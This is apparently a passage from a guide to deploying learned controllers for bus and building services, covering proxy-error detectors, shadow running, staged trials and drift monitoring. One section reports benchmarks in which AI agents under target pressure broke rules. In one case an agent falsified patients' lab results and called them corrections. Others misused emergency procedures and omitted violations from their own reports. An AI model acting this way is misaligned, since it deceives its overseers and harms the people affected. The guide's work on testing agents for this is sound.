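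Two of the detectors average the disagreement over a run, one using the Hellinger distance and the other a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The third takes the range, the largest Hellinger distance minus the smallest. If two bus controllers agree at 99 stops and disagree completely at the hundredth, the average is 0.01 but the range is 1.

The table shows how often each detector would rate a randomly chosen problematic controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

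| Simulation and error in the proxy | Controllers (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
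| Pandemic, wrong concept | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so none would be safe to use alone. The samples are also small, so the 81% in the first row means only 17 correct rankings out of 21 possible pairs. Pan and colleagues offered the detectors as baselines for others to improve.

A more basic problem is that the detectors measure difference, not harm. A much better controller may differ a lot from the trusted one, and a bad controller that shares the trusted one's faults will look normal. An operator can still use the distances to decide which moments people should review first.

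### From the simulator to the street

Chen and colleagues group the obstacles to using learned signals on real streets under four headings:

- **Detection.** Sensors buried in the road wear out, and cameras are less accurate at night, in bad weather and on fast roads.
- **Communication.** A weak connection between junctions can lose or delay messages.
- **Rules and explanation.** A city needs to know that the controller obeys safety rules, and its engineers need to understand its decisions.
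- **Different road users.** Pedestrians, buses and fire engines have different needs from cars.

Learned signal controllers were rarely deployed compared with how often they were simulated. Chen and colleagues overstated this when they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed one. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton had reported in 2020 that some of their controllers had gone on to control real traffic at the Manchester junction.

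In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They trained controllers in one simulation and ran them in another, which stood in for the real street and differed from the first in one respect at a time. They then tried 18 methods of closing the gap between the two, on ten road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China.

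| What differed | How the researchers changed it | Did the remedies help? | A similar problem on a bus route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Noisy, broken or short-range detectors | Unreliably | A camera misses a wheelchair user in a crowd |
| Action | Late signal changes, or rules that forbid some changes | Reliably | The driver receives the signal to leave 30 seconds late |
| Behaviour | Different driving, heavier loads, rain or snow | Unreliably | Boarding takes longer on icy pavements |
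| Objective | A true score that also counts emissions and near-collisions | Unreliably | The operator also cares about smooth driving |

All four differences made the controllers perform worse. Late signal changes did the most damage but were among the easiest to correct, using methods that predicted the traffic at the moment the change would take effect. Broken detectors did the least damage of the sensing faults, but even the best remedy for them tended to make performance worse. So an operator can't assume that a supplier's "robust" training helps, and should compare the controller with and without it.

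Of three remedies for a mismatch in objectives, only using test runs to estimate the weights in the true score improved on doing nothing. An operator who has already written down the qualities and floors could give the designers much of that information directly.

The "real" street in this study was also a simulation, and it contained only vehicles. Al Rafi and colleagues leave pedestrians to future work, so their results may miss the gaps that matter most to people on foot.

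### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new controller receives live data and records what it would do, while the existing system or staff continue to run the service. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, places this step after simulation and before a limited release. Shadow running does not affect riders, because the controller does not act on its decisions.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes learned software that sets the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The team trained the software on a simulated 7-mile stretch, tested it on a simulated 17-mile stretch, and added rules that it could not break. Then they fed it live sensor data without letting it control the signs. It took control on 8 March 2024 and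 made about 10 million decisions through April.

Under one of the fixed rules, limits may fall by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach a queue. A sequence of 70, 60 and 50 is valid, but 70, 50 and 30 is not. The reward already encouraged gradual reductions, but the researchers knew from earlier tests that the software could still break the rule. They therefore removed the invalid choices before the software made its selection. Other safeguards could replace its choice afterwards.

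In live use, these safeguards did not intervene in up to 98% of the software's decisions. Operators can calculate the same share during shadow running. A low share would suggest that the street differs from the simulator or that training did not teach the rules. A high share only means that the rules allowed the commands. If no rule covers wheelchair users, a bus controller could leave them behind all day without the safeguards intervening.

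The most useful part of shadow running is reviewing the disagreements. Suppose a bus route has 400 departures from stops each day, and the controller and the driver disagree at 20 of them. A reviewer who knows the route can look at all 20 and find out why. If the controller would have left after 20 seconds while the driver was still lowering the ramp, the reviewer can easily see the fault before it causes a passenger to miss the bus.

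Reviewers should also check some of the cases where the controller and the driver agreed, especially those where somebody needed the ramp. If drivers already leave wheelchair users behind and the controller would do the same, the log will show agreement.

Shadow running can't show the effects of the controller's decisions, because they are never carried out. If the controller would have sent a bus away early, the actual driver still waits, and the controller's next decision starts from where the bus actually is. A small error that would build up over a trip therefore disappears at every stop. On the highway, drivers could not respond to speed limits that the signs never displayed. The controller was trained on the assumption that only 5% of drivers would comply, which only live signs could test.

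### Releasing the controller in stages

The next step is to let the controller run a few bus routes, or a few floors of a building, while similar ones stay on the old system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a full release only after the operator has tested both the monitoring and the return to the old system. Louisville's school district had a similar plan to start with a small number of schools, but dropped it.

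The first routes should include some that wheelchair users ride regularly, with extra staff to help if the controller fails. A trial on an easy route could go perfectly without showing how the controller handles wheelchair boarding.

A comparison group separates the controller's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the number of wheelchair users left behind rises from 4 to 9 in every 100 on the trial route, while snow raises it from 4 to 7 on a similar route without the controller. The controller's estimated effect is 2 more in every 100, not 5. Because so few wheelchair users board on most routes, an operator would need a long trial to be confident of such a difference.

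Two routes are never quite alike, so an operator can instead test the controller on a single route, turning it on for some days and off for others in random order. This is called a *switchback* experiment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the ordinary tools of companies that run learned software, along with shadow tests and trials on a small share of live traffic. The survey also finds that these companies usually give the software only a narrow part of a decision and keep the surrounding system, which makes it easier to return to the old method.

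Effects can carry over from one period to the next. If the controller leaves the buses badly spaced when the old system takes over at noon, the old system's results will look worse than they should. Switching overnight avoids this on a bus route. In a heated building, the effects may take several days to fade, especially with underfloor heating.

Alternation is also poor at detecting harm that changes people's habits. A wheelchair user who has been left behind twice may stop taking the bus. That person is then missing from both the "on" days and the "off" days, so comparing them doesn't show the harm.

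Shared vehicles create another problem, called *spillover*. Suppose routes A and B have the same number of riders, share a pool of spare buses, and each have an average wait of 8 minutes. The controller runs only route A and calls in a spare whenever a gap opens. The average wait falls to 7 minutes on A but rises to 9 on B, which no longer has spares when it needs them. In a comparison of the two routes, the controller appears to save 2 minutes per rider, but the average wait across both routes is still 8 minutes.

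The operator should switch every route that shares the pool at the same time, or compare the pool with a separate depot. Alternating days on route A alone would not solve the problem, because service on B would get worse on the days when A improved. Rooms that share heat cause the same error in building trials.

The operator should decide before the trial what would end it. For the boarding floor, the operator could return the route to the old system the same day if a bus with a free space leaves even one wheelchair user behind. Staff can practise switching back on a quiet morning, when a mistake would affect few people.

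### Language-model agents with targets to meet

Transit agencies can now also buy agents built on language models, such as the Optibus scheduling product. These agents read instructions, use software tools and choose their own steps, so an operator can't review every possible action in advance. Researchers test such agents by setting a target that the agent can't reach without breaking a rule, then counting how often it breaks one.

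*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such scenarios, five of them in logistics, supply chains and industry. In a medical example, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It changed the laboratory results of 25 others and described the changes as data corrections.

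In the 2026 version of the benchmark, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero to 62.8% across 12 models and was at least 25% for nine of them. These rates cover all 40 scenarios, so they are only a rough guide to logistics.

| Model | Runs with a deliberate violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% |

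Newer models were not always safer. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate fell in five cases and rose in four. It rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. An operator should therefore repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Results also depended heavily on the setting. Agents manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a scientific paper for a journal, but in 4.5% when doing nearly the same work for a grant renewal. A good score on someone else's scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how a controller will behave at a bus depot.

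It also matters where the operator writes the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces, including a manufacturer and a retailer. In each of the 97 scenarios, the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task referred to. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to keep going until the work was done.

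| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the document. When they were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. The averages also combine two very different groups of models. Without the pressure, six models broke document rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six did so in at most 6.2%.

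These rates don't predict how often an agent would break rules in ordinary work, because most tasks don't force a choice between the rule and the target. But dispatchers face such choices whenever they are short of drivers or buses, which is also when they would most want an agent's help.

The comparison suggests putting important limits in the agent's instructions as well as in the staff manual. Building them into the tools is safer still, so that the rostering software refuses an illegal shift no matter who requests it. Any emergency option needs the same protection. In the violations that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the agent most often broke the rules by using an exception procedure after the normal one had failed, even though the conditions for using it were not met.

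An operator can build a similar test from its own work. For example, it could give the agent a copy of the rostering software with an emergency option available, and ask it to fill every open shift by 6 pm when the only available driver has not had the required rest. The operator should run the test many times, with and without pressure to finish, and score it from the final roster, because Lee and colleagues found that agents often left the violation out of their own reports.

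## Measuring hidden qualities and detecting a slow decline

Even a controller that passes every test can do harm later, because riders, traffic and the controller itself keep changing. The operator must therefore keep measuring the qualities that the controller doesn't optimise. A recent Los Angeles audit of human drivers' decisions shows how unreliable the usual records can be, and the operator of an automated service would depend on the same kinds of record.

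### Two records that barely overlap

A *pass-up* occurs when a bus leaves a waiting passenger behind. LA Metro's *Review of Metro Bus Pass-Ups* (2025), which consultants wrote for the agency's inspector general, covers the year to June 2024. LA Metro recorded 121,536 pass-ups that year, using codes that drivers enter when a bus is full. Riders made 5,186 complaints about pass-ups, or one for every 23 recorded, not counting complaints about disability access. The drivers' record therefore looks far more complete.

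The consultants then picked 50 complaints at random from the second half of 2024 and obtained the drivers' logs for 46 of the shifts. Forty-one logs were empty, and the other five contained nothing about the pass-up. Some of the complaints were probably mistaken, since LA Metro had refuted a third of the previous year's, but the drivers had not logged any pass-ups that did occur.

The two records seem to cover different events. The drivers' code is for full buses, but in about half of the complaints the rider believed that the driver knew they were waiting and chose not to stop. Drivers have little reason to log riders they chose to pass, and they can't log riders they never saw. The true number of pass-ups is therefore higher than either record shows, by an unknown amount.

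Complaints and drivers' codes also point to different bus lines. On line 18, which runs every 10 minutes, LA Metro had 6,888 recorded pass-ups and 74 complaints. On line 155, which runs every hour, it had 29 recorded pass-ups and 38 complaints. People often complain when they lose an hour but seldom when they lose ten minutes. An operator who relied on complaints per rider would therefore investigate line 155 first, while one who relied on the drivers' codes would start with line 18.

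The consultants wanted logs from the year under review, but LA Metro stores them for only six months. To detect a two-year decline, an operator has to keep the raw records for more than two years.

### What each instrument misses

| Instrument | What it records well | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration sensor | Every hard stop on every trip | Treats an emergency stop and a bad habit alike |
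| Carbon dioxide sensor | Air supply at one spot | Drifts with age, and reads low beside a door or window |
| Ramp counter | Boardings that took place | Omits people who could not board |
| Unannounced testers | What happened, whether or not a rider would complain | Few rides, and drivers may recognise the testers |
| Rider surveys and panels | What riders felt, and why | Omit people who have stopped travelling |
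| Complaints | Problems that nobody expected | Depend on the rider's time, confidence and hope of an answer |
| Staff reports | Causes that riders can't see | Staff may leave out their own mistakes |

Of these instruments, only sensors can cover every trip, but their counts are hard to interpret without a denominator. New York's transit authority publishes the monthly number of ramp and lift deployments. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Metropolitan Transportation Authority’s Express Bus Accessibility and User Satisfaction*, that total combines local and express buses, so auditors had to request the express figures and subtract them. Even in the separate totals, a drop could mean that fewer wheelchair users came to the stops or that buses left more of them behind. To distinguish the two, the operator also needs the number of people who tried to board.

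Complaints work badly when nobody deals with them. A wheelchair user in London repeatedly reported bus drivers who failed to put the ramp out or drove off before she was secure. In April 2026, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Transport for London (25 012 443)* (2026) found fault with how the transport authority had handled her complaints. This is one case, but few riders would take a complaint as far as an ombudsman, and the figures don't distinguish riders who give up from those who are satisfied.

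Staff and riders can describe the same event differently. The Los Angeles consultants surveyed drivers who had received pass-up complaints, and 78% of the 259 who replied said a pass-up could happen because the passenger was not at the stop. Both sides may be honest, because trees, shelters and darkness hide people from drivers. Video can settle some of these disputes if someone reviews it. Of 120 complaints against the ten drivers who had received the most, LA Metro closed 74 as inconclusive, mostly because there was no video or nobody had yet reviewed it.

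Surveys have the opposite problem, since a very large one can still miss the people who matter most. LA Metro's *Fall '25 On-Board Customer Satisfaction Survey* (2026) collected 18,238 responses about buses, including ratings of comfort. With a random sample of that size, chance would shift a percentage by less than one point. But everyone who answered was on a bus, so the survey missed people who had stopped riding.

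Surveys can also be slow. *Refining Your Bus Journey method trial findings* (2022) reports that results from Britain's national bus passenger survey took so long to appear that they delayed the industry's response. Fieldwork then stopped during the Covid pandemic, when bus services were changing quickly.

A panel can explain what a score means. Washington has a standing panel, the WMATA Riders' Advisory Council, and its *Rider's Advisory Council Annual Report FY26* (2026) has a separate section on accessibility. But panel members are volunteers who still use the service, so an operator should also recruit people who find it difficult to use at all.

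In a small test, the Spinal Injuries Association gave six people with spinal cord injuries 48 hours' notice to plan and make a journey to central London by two forms of public transport. *Our public transport challenge to London exposes accessibility failures* (2026) reports that only one of them managed it. Six people are too few to establish a failure rate, but the test covered the whole journey, so it could catch problems that arise long before anyone reaches the bus.

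### People who stop travelling stop complaining

The most serious bias is that almost every instrument in the table misses people who have stopped using the service. Disability Rights UK (2024) found that drivers' behaviour sometimes affected whether disabled people could travel at all. Someone who has given up on the bus does not complain, fill in an on-board survey or need the ramp.

A count of failures can hide a decline when failures drive riders away. Suppose 100 wheelchair users each make one trip a week, and 2% of boardings fail. A new version of the controller raises the failure rate to 10%, and half of the riders who fail to board never come back. Failures jump from 2 a week to 10, and about 5% of the remaining riders then leave each week. By week 32, only 19 riders are left, and they have fewer than 2 failures a week. The count is back to normal, but each boarding is still five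 times as likely to fail as before the change. If a constant share of failures leads to complaints, complaints follow the same curve.

Dividing failures by attempted boardings solves the problem in this example, since the rate stays at 10%, but it won't work in every case. If people with heavy powered wheelchairs are the most likely to be left behind, they stop riding first, and the failure rate among the remaining riders falls even though the service hasn't improved.

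The operator therefore needs to look directly for people who aren't using the service. Where disabled riders have their own travel pass, staff can count the different passes used this month and in the same month last year, then telephone some of the people who have stopped using theirs. Staff should ask for consent when issuing the pass, because these records reveal who is disabled. A household survey can also reach people who don't travel. The London Assembly's *Accessibility & Inclusion in Transport Planning* recommends that Transport for London update its travel survey to collect more detail on the needs of different groups.

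### Testers who keep coming back

Paid testers avoid this bias because they keep riding even after a bad trip. LA Metro has one of the better documented programmes. Six wheelchair users sued the agency for failing to meet disability law, and the August 2011 settlement required an enhanced "mystery rider" programme. The terms were due to end in 2016, but the board voted in 2015 to continue them.

LA Metro's *Mystery Rider Program (ADA/LEP)* (2022) sets out the design. Each quarter, a contractor makes up to:

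- 600 observations on LA Metro's own buses
- 120 on buses that other companies run for it
- 30 on its on-demand service, Metro Micro
- 120 "special rides", which the agency can request wherever it suspects a problem

Testers record wheelchair boardings and pass-ups, whether the driver secures the wheelchair correctly and offers the lap and shoulder belts, and how the driver treats disabled customers. Staff use the results to follow trends and find weaknesses. Special rides help investigate suspicions, but an operator should leave them out of the trend, because otherwise service would appear worse in quarters with many suspicions.

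The programme also tests how staff serve people who speak little English. Altogether, the contract allows about 1,110 observations and phone calls a quarter. It costs at most $1,465,308 over five years, or roughly $66 per observation or call if the agency uses all of them.

London's programme concentrates on driving. Assessors board buses covertly and score the driver on braking, acceleration, steering and other categories. The contract described by Transport for London (2021) required about 7,700 assessments across 540 routes. The rota assigns assessors to routes rather than drivers, so drivers with bad reputations don't get extra visits that would distort the average. Transport for London's *TfL 97139 Driver Quality Monitoring 2026* (2026) adds that an assessment lasts about 20 minutes and gives a score from 1 to 4 in each category.

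These scores would be a good guardrail for smooth driving, which the controller in the bus example could sacrifice. But 7,700 assessments are only about 14 per route, which is plenty to detect a change across London or at one large company but too few for a single route.

### How many boardings to observe

An operator can work out beforehand how many observations it needs. Let *p*₁ be the old failure rate and *p*₂ the rate it wants to be able to detect. The number of boardings to observe in each period is approximately

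*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the comparison will wrongly show a change 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the change if it is real.

For a rise in failed ramp boardings from 2% to 4%:

1. (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
2. 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.058
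3. (0.04 − 0.02)² = 0.0004
4. *n* = 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The operator needs to observe about 1,140 boardings before the change and another 1,140 after it. LA Metro's testers make 600 observations a quarter. Even if every observation included a ramp boarding, they would need almost six months for each period, and the comparison would cost about $150,000 at $66 per observation. With only 600 boardings in each period, they could reliably detect a rise from 2% to 5%, but not a smaller one.

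A much smaller audit can still be worth doing. In St. Louis, an inspector rode and observed ten buses unannounced, and Metro Transit (2024) reports that three of the drivers stopped unreasonably far from the kerb. If those ten were a random sample, the true share of drivers who do this could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That is enough to show the problem exists and is worth fixing, but a second audit of ten buses could not show whether it was getting better.

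### What a small operator can do

An operator with ten ramp boardings a week would need more than two years to observe 1,140 of them. It has several cheaper options.

An operator with ten boardings a week can check every one instead of a sample, because the video runs to perhaps half an hour. Someone who watches all of it can investigate each failure.

An operator can also measure time instead of counting failures, because a duration contains more information than a yes or no. If the time a bus stops for a ramp boarding has a standard deviation of 40 seconds, detecting a 20-second drop in the average takes 2 × 7.84 × 40² ÷ 20² ≈ 63 boardings in each period. A faster ramp may also shorten the stop without making the service worse, so the operator should treat a drop as a reason to watch the video.

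A simple rule can catch a large rise in the failure rate. If a route has 20 ramp boardings a month, the operator could investigate any month with two or more failures. At a 2% failure rate, the rule would flag about 6% of months by chance, or one month every year and a half. If the rate jumped to 10%, it would flag 61% of months. It would often miss a rise to 4%.

Riders can do some of the testing. VTA, the transit agency in Santa Clara County, California, asks clients to book a trip as usual and complete a survey about its safety, reliability and accessibility. VTA then credits the cost of the trip to their account, according to its *Mystery Rider Program*, and each client can take part only once. This method is inexpensive and uses people with disabilities making journeys they need. But clients choose their own trips, so the trips aren't a random sample, and people who have already given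 up on the service are unlikely to book one.

### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Comparing two periods is useful when the operator knows the date of a change. A quiet decline has no known date, so the operator needs a method that checks the figures every week. In this example, a bus company has 400 ramp boardings a week across its network and a long record of 2% failures, which means that it expects 8 failures a week. (The 2% is a baseline for detecting change. It isn't the floor, which may be much stricter.)

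The ordinary *control chart* plots each week's failures against a limit three standard deviations above the average. Here the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8, so the limit is 8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4, and any week with 17 or more failures sets off an alarm. This works well for sudden, large increases. But if the average rises to 12 a week, only about one week in ten reaches 17, so the alarm takes about ten weeks on average. It is slow because it depends on a single week's count, so a run of moderately bad weeks doesn't trigger it.

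A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up the evidence. Each week, the company takes the number of failures, subtracts 10, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would go below zero, it resets to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. Written as a formula, with *x* for the week's failures and *S* for the running total:

*S*(this week) = max(0, *S*(last week) + *x* − 10)

The company subtracts 10 because that is halfway between the normal level of 8 and the level of 12 it wants to detect. The total therefore tends to fall by 2 in a normal week and to grow by 2 a week after a rise to 12.

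| Week | Failures | Failures minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 14 | +4 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | +2 | 8 |
| 7 | 13 | +3 | 11 (alarm) |

No week comes near 17, so the ordinary chart would never have raised an alarm. If the total were not reset at zero, a good year would build up a large negative total, and the service could then get worse for months before the total climbed back to zero.

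At 12 failures a week, the total reaches 10 in about five weeks on average. At 16 a week (a 4% failure rate), it takes about two weeks. Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If the average rises only to 9, the alarm takes about a year to go off, and a company that wants to detect such a small change needs to subtract a number closer to 8.

The company must not recalculate the baseline of 8 every year from recent results. If weekly failures rise by one each year and the baseline rises with them, every new level will look normal on the chart.

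If the number of boardings varies, the company can subtract 2.5% of that week's boardings instead of a fixed 10. It can also keep a separate chart for each depot or group of users, since a rise at one depot may not show up in the network total.

Los Angeles also has an alarm for wheelchair pass-ups, but it is much less sensitive. LA Metro adjusts the service on a line if its pass-up rate averages more than 6% over six months. The average across all lines was 2.38%, and no line passed 6% for the full year. A typical line's rate could therefore more than double without setting off the alarm. If the rate jumped from 2.38% to 7%, the six-month average would take nearly five months to reach 6%. The consultants recommended a 3% threshold. They also found no record that anyone was carrying out the six-month check.

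### Finding the false-alarm rate by simulation

Any alarm will sometimes go off by chance. For the cumulative-sum chart, the easiest way to find out how often is to simulate a service in which nothing has changed:

1. Set the running total to zero.
2. Generate a week of 400 boardings, each with a 2% chance of failure, and count the failures.
3. Update the total with the formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total reaches 10, then note how many weeks that took.
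5. Run the whole procedure 10,000 times and average the results.

The average is about 400 weeks, so this chart gives a false alarm roughly once in eight years. The ordinary chart gives one about every 300 weeks, so in this example it is worse both at detecting a decline and at avoiding false alarms. A company with 20 such charts, each covering 400 boardings a week, should expect a false alarm on one of them about every 20 weeks. If that is too often, the company can raise the threshold above 10 and run the simulation again. Running the simulation with a failure rate of 3% in step 2 shows how much longer real alarms would take at the higher threshold.

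The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the true normal level is 9 failures a week and the company believes it is 8, false alarms come about once a year instead of once every eight years. Real failures also cluster because a snowstorm, for example, affects every boarding that week. To allow for this, the company can replace step 2 with stretches of several consecutive weeks drawn at random from its records from before the controller arrived.

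### Finding out whether the controller is to blame

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, but the cause may be the weather, demand or staffing. In LA Metro's records, the ten lines with the highest cancellations had a wheelchair pass-up rate of 3.94%, against an average of 2.38%. When a trip is cancelled, the next bus has to carry two loads of passengers, so a driver shortage could produce the same alarm as a bad controller. The same audit found that pass-ups in Winnipeg peak each September as students start new routines. A controller introduced in August would therefore seem to have increased pass-ups by October, whatever its actual effect.

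To rule out such causes, the company can compare each month with the same month in earlier years. It can also use a comparison group, as in a staged release, made up of routes with similar crowding, cancellations and school traffic.

However, adjusting for crowding can be a mistake. If the controller caused the crowding by spacing the buses badly or running fewer of them, comparing only equally crowded buses hides the harm the analyst is looking for. It is safer to adjust for things the controller can't influence, such as snow and school holidays, and to treat crowding as another possible result of its decisions.

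Recording a code for the cause of each failure can help operators find out why a service is getting worse. One LA Metro report on 2,131 wheelchair pass-ups attributes 1,999 to crowding, 69 to wheelchair spaces already in use and 15 to mechanical faults. The other 48 have no reported reason or are coded as "other". A rise in mechanical faults would suggest a maintenance problem. But if a controller told a driver to leave before a wheelchair user had boarded, none of the specific codes would fit. An operator that introduces such a controller needs to add a code for pass-ups caused by its instructions.

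The next thing to check is the log of changes to the controller, which should give the date and time of every retraining, the data used, and any new objective, weight, limit or permitted action. It should also include changes made by people, such as new timetables, because planners may have removed spare minutes based on the controller's results. Operators can use the cumulative-sum chart to decide where in the log to look, because a lasting rise most likely began just after the chart's total was last at zero, which in the table was at the end of week 2.

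A matching date is only a clue. If the company retrains the controller every four weeks, a randomly chosen week has a 75% chance of containing a retraining or being next to a week that does. With daily retraining, as in the Indiana house, every date matches. The company can make the log more informative by retraining less often, or by updating different depots in different weeks and checking whether each depot's failures rise after its own update.

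The most direct test is to bring back the old settings for a trial period. If failures drop, then rise again when the newer version returns, the controller is very probably the cause. To distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 2% rate, the company needs 1,140 boardings under each version, or about three weeks at 400 a week. To distinguish 3% from 2%, it needs about 3,800 under each version, or almost ten weeks. The chart can therefore signal a problem well before anyone can prove the cause.

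Failures may also stay high after the old settings return, even if the controller caused the rise. Drivers may have got used to leaving quickly, or the timetable may no longer include the spare minutes the old system relied on. The trial should restore the old timetable too, and supervisors should tell drivers they have time to wait. Ramp use over a few weeks is a poor measure of success, because people who gave up on the bus won't know that it has improved.

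### When the guardrail becomes a target

A guardrail measure is informative partly because nobody is trying to improve it directly. Once managers or contractors have a reason to improve it, they can do so without improving the service, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A company that has to report few failed boardings can train its drivers, or let them record failed boardings as "passenger not at the stop". If the target is the number of ramp deployments, a driver can meet it by lowering the ramp at an empty stop.

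Los Angeles has tried strict targets for wheelchair access. A settlement described by LA Metro (2000) set minimum percentages for buses leaving with working lifts and for drivers boarding wheelchair users at scheduled stops, and enforced them with fines. Eleven years later, the agency settled the lawsuit that led to the enhanced tester programme. The later dispute suggests that the targets had no lasting effect on their own, though it doesn't prove that they failed, because the earlier agreement was to last only 33 months.

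Rotating the measures prevents staff from concentrating on a few figures. The operator could keep a list of nine, choose three at random each quarter, and not announce them until the quarter is over. But rotation leaves gaps in the record, and a cumulative-sum chart needs an unbroken one. A sensible compromise is to collect the most important measures all the time and rotate the rest.

Another option is to keep some measures out of contracts. Under London Bus Services Limited's *Framework Agreement for the Provision of Bus Services in Greater London* (2016), bus companies gain or lose performance payments based on service indicators (QSIs). The agreement covers a mystery traveller survey in a separate schedule. A company has less reason to manipulate a measure that doesn't affect its income, but also less reason to improve what that measure describes. London Assembly's *Value added* recommends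 the opposite approach, judging bus companies on driving and the operation of wheelchair ramps as well as reliability.

Both arguments have merit, and an operator can satisfy much of each by measuring the same quality in two ways. The contract could set a maximum rate of failed boardings, based on the company's own records. Unannounced testers would measure failed boardings separately, and no payment would depend on their results. If the company reports that failures have fallen from 4% to 1% but the testers still find 4%, the service has not improved.

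Finally, operators can audit by hand. Each month, someone outside the responsible department could watch video of 60 randomly chosen boardings that were logged as successful. If 5% of all boardings logged as successful were really failures, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The reviewer should also watch some stops where the log shows no boarding, because the most complete failures leave no entry. In Los Angeles, the consultants found the gaps in the drivers' logs only because they started from the riders' complaints.

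## Responding to a decline, and who can compel a response

Suppose that at the bus company with 400 boardings a week, failed ramp boardings rise from 8 a week to 16 and trigger an alarm on the cumulative-sum chart. If the new version of the controller is the cause and the company leaves it running during a three-month investigation, buses will leave about 100 extra people behind (13 weeks × 8). If the alarm is false, going back to the old settings makes service slightly less punctual for a few weeks. The company should therefore restore the old settings before it has proof that the controller is the cause.

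### What to do after an alarm

1. **Protect the people affected.** On the same day, supervisors tell drivers to ignore the signal to leave while anyone is boarding, and send an accessible taxi for anybody a bus leaves behind.
2. **Go back to the last accepted settings.** Staff first copy the logs, the video and the current version of the controller, so that the evidence survives. The last accepted version is the most recent one that somebody checked against the floors. After a slow decline it may be months old, because last week's version is probably almost as bad as this week's.
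3. **Find the cause.** Analysts replay the same mornings through both versions. They put the newer one back on the street only if the replays don't settle the question, and then only with extra staff at the stops.
4. **Repair the objective, the limit or the input.** The repaired version has to pass the tests for every floor, since minutes restored to boarding may come out of smooth driving.
5. **Compensate riders.** The company pays from its own records wherever video or a travel pass identifies the person. Uber's wait-time case showed how few of the people affected complain.
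6. **Reopen the list of qualities.** If riders found the problem before the chart did, the list probably lacks a row, or a row lacks a good measure.

The company should also contact people who stopped travelling and tell them what has changed.

### Who can stop the controller

At every hour of service, someone on duty needs the authority to suspend the controller without asking the vendor or the manager whose budget depends on the savings. On a bus network, the control-room supervisor is the natural choice, and needs a switch that works when the vendor's office is closed. Drivers need a narrower power to overrule a single instruction. Restarting the controller should be harder than suspending it, and should require approval from someone responsible for the floors, such as the head of accessibility.

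Formal authority to switch off an automated system is of little use if the operator can no longer run the old service. Suppose a round trip on a bus route used to take 160 minutes, including recovery time, so a departure every 16 minutes needed 10 buses. After the automated controller was introduced, planners cut the round trip to 144 minutes and moved one bus elsewhere. If the company restores the 160-minute round trip with the remaining 9 buses, a bus will leave every 17.8 minutes (160 ÷ 9). Riders will wait longer, so the supervisor will hesitate to switch the controller off.

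The company can also lose the staff and data it would need to return to the old system. Dispatchers who spaced the buses by radio may have retired, and the old software may depend on a data feed that the company has cancelled. The company could keep the tenth bus as a spare for the first year, run one day a month under the old system, and keep paying for the old feed. These steps delay part of the saving, but without them the company can't undo its decision.

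### What the contract pays for

A vendor's contract can create the loss before anyone sets a weight. Suppose a vendor earns 30% of whatever its software saves. The vendor can save $1 million a year by removing waste and another $200,000 by cutting boardings short, but the shorter boardings would raise the failure rate from 2% to 6%, adding 832 failed boardings a year.

| How the operator pays | Vendor's yearly gain from cutting boardings short |
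|---|---|
| 30% of savings | $60,000 |
| 30% of savings, less $50 for each failed boarding | $18,400 |
| 30% of savings, but nothing for a quarter with more than 3% failures | −$300,000 |
| Flat fee | $0 |

The $50 charge has the same weakness as a penalty in an objective function, because the vendor still profits from the harm unless the charge exceeds about $72. The third contract sets a floor, and a vendor that falls below it by cutting boardings short loses its whole fee. But after missing the floor early in a quarter, the vendor has nothing more to lose until the next quarter. A sensible contract would therefore also charge for each failure and let the operator suspend the controller. In return, the vendor will ask for a higher price or for exceptions covering snow and driver shortages, and the operator should define those exceptions narrowly.

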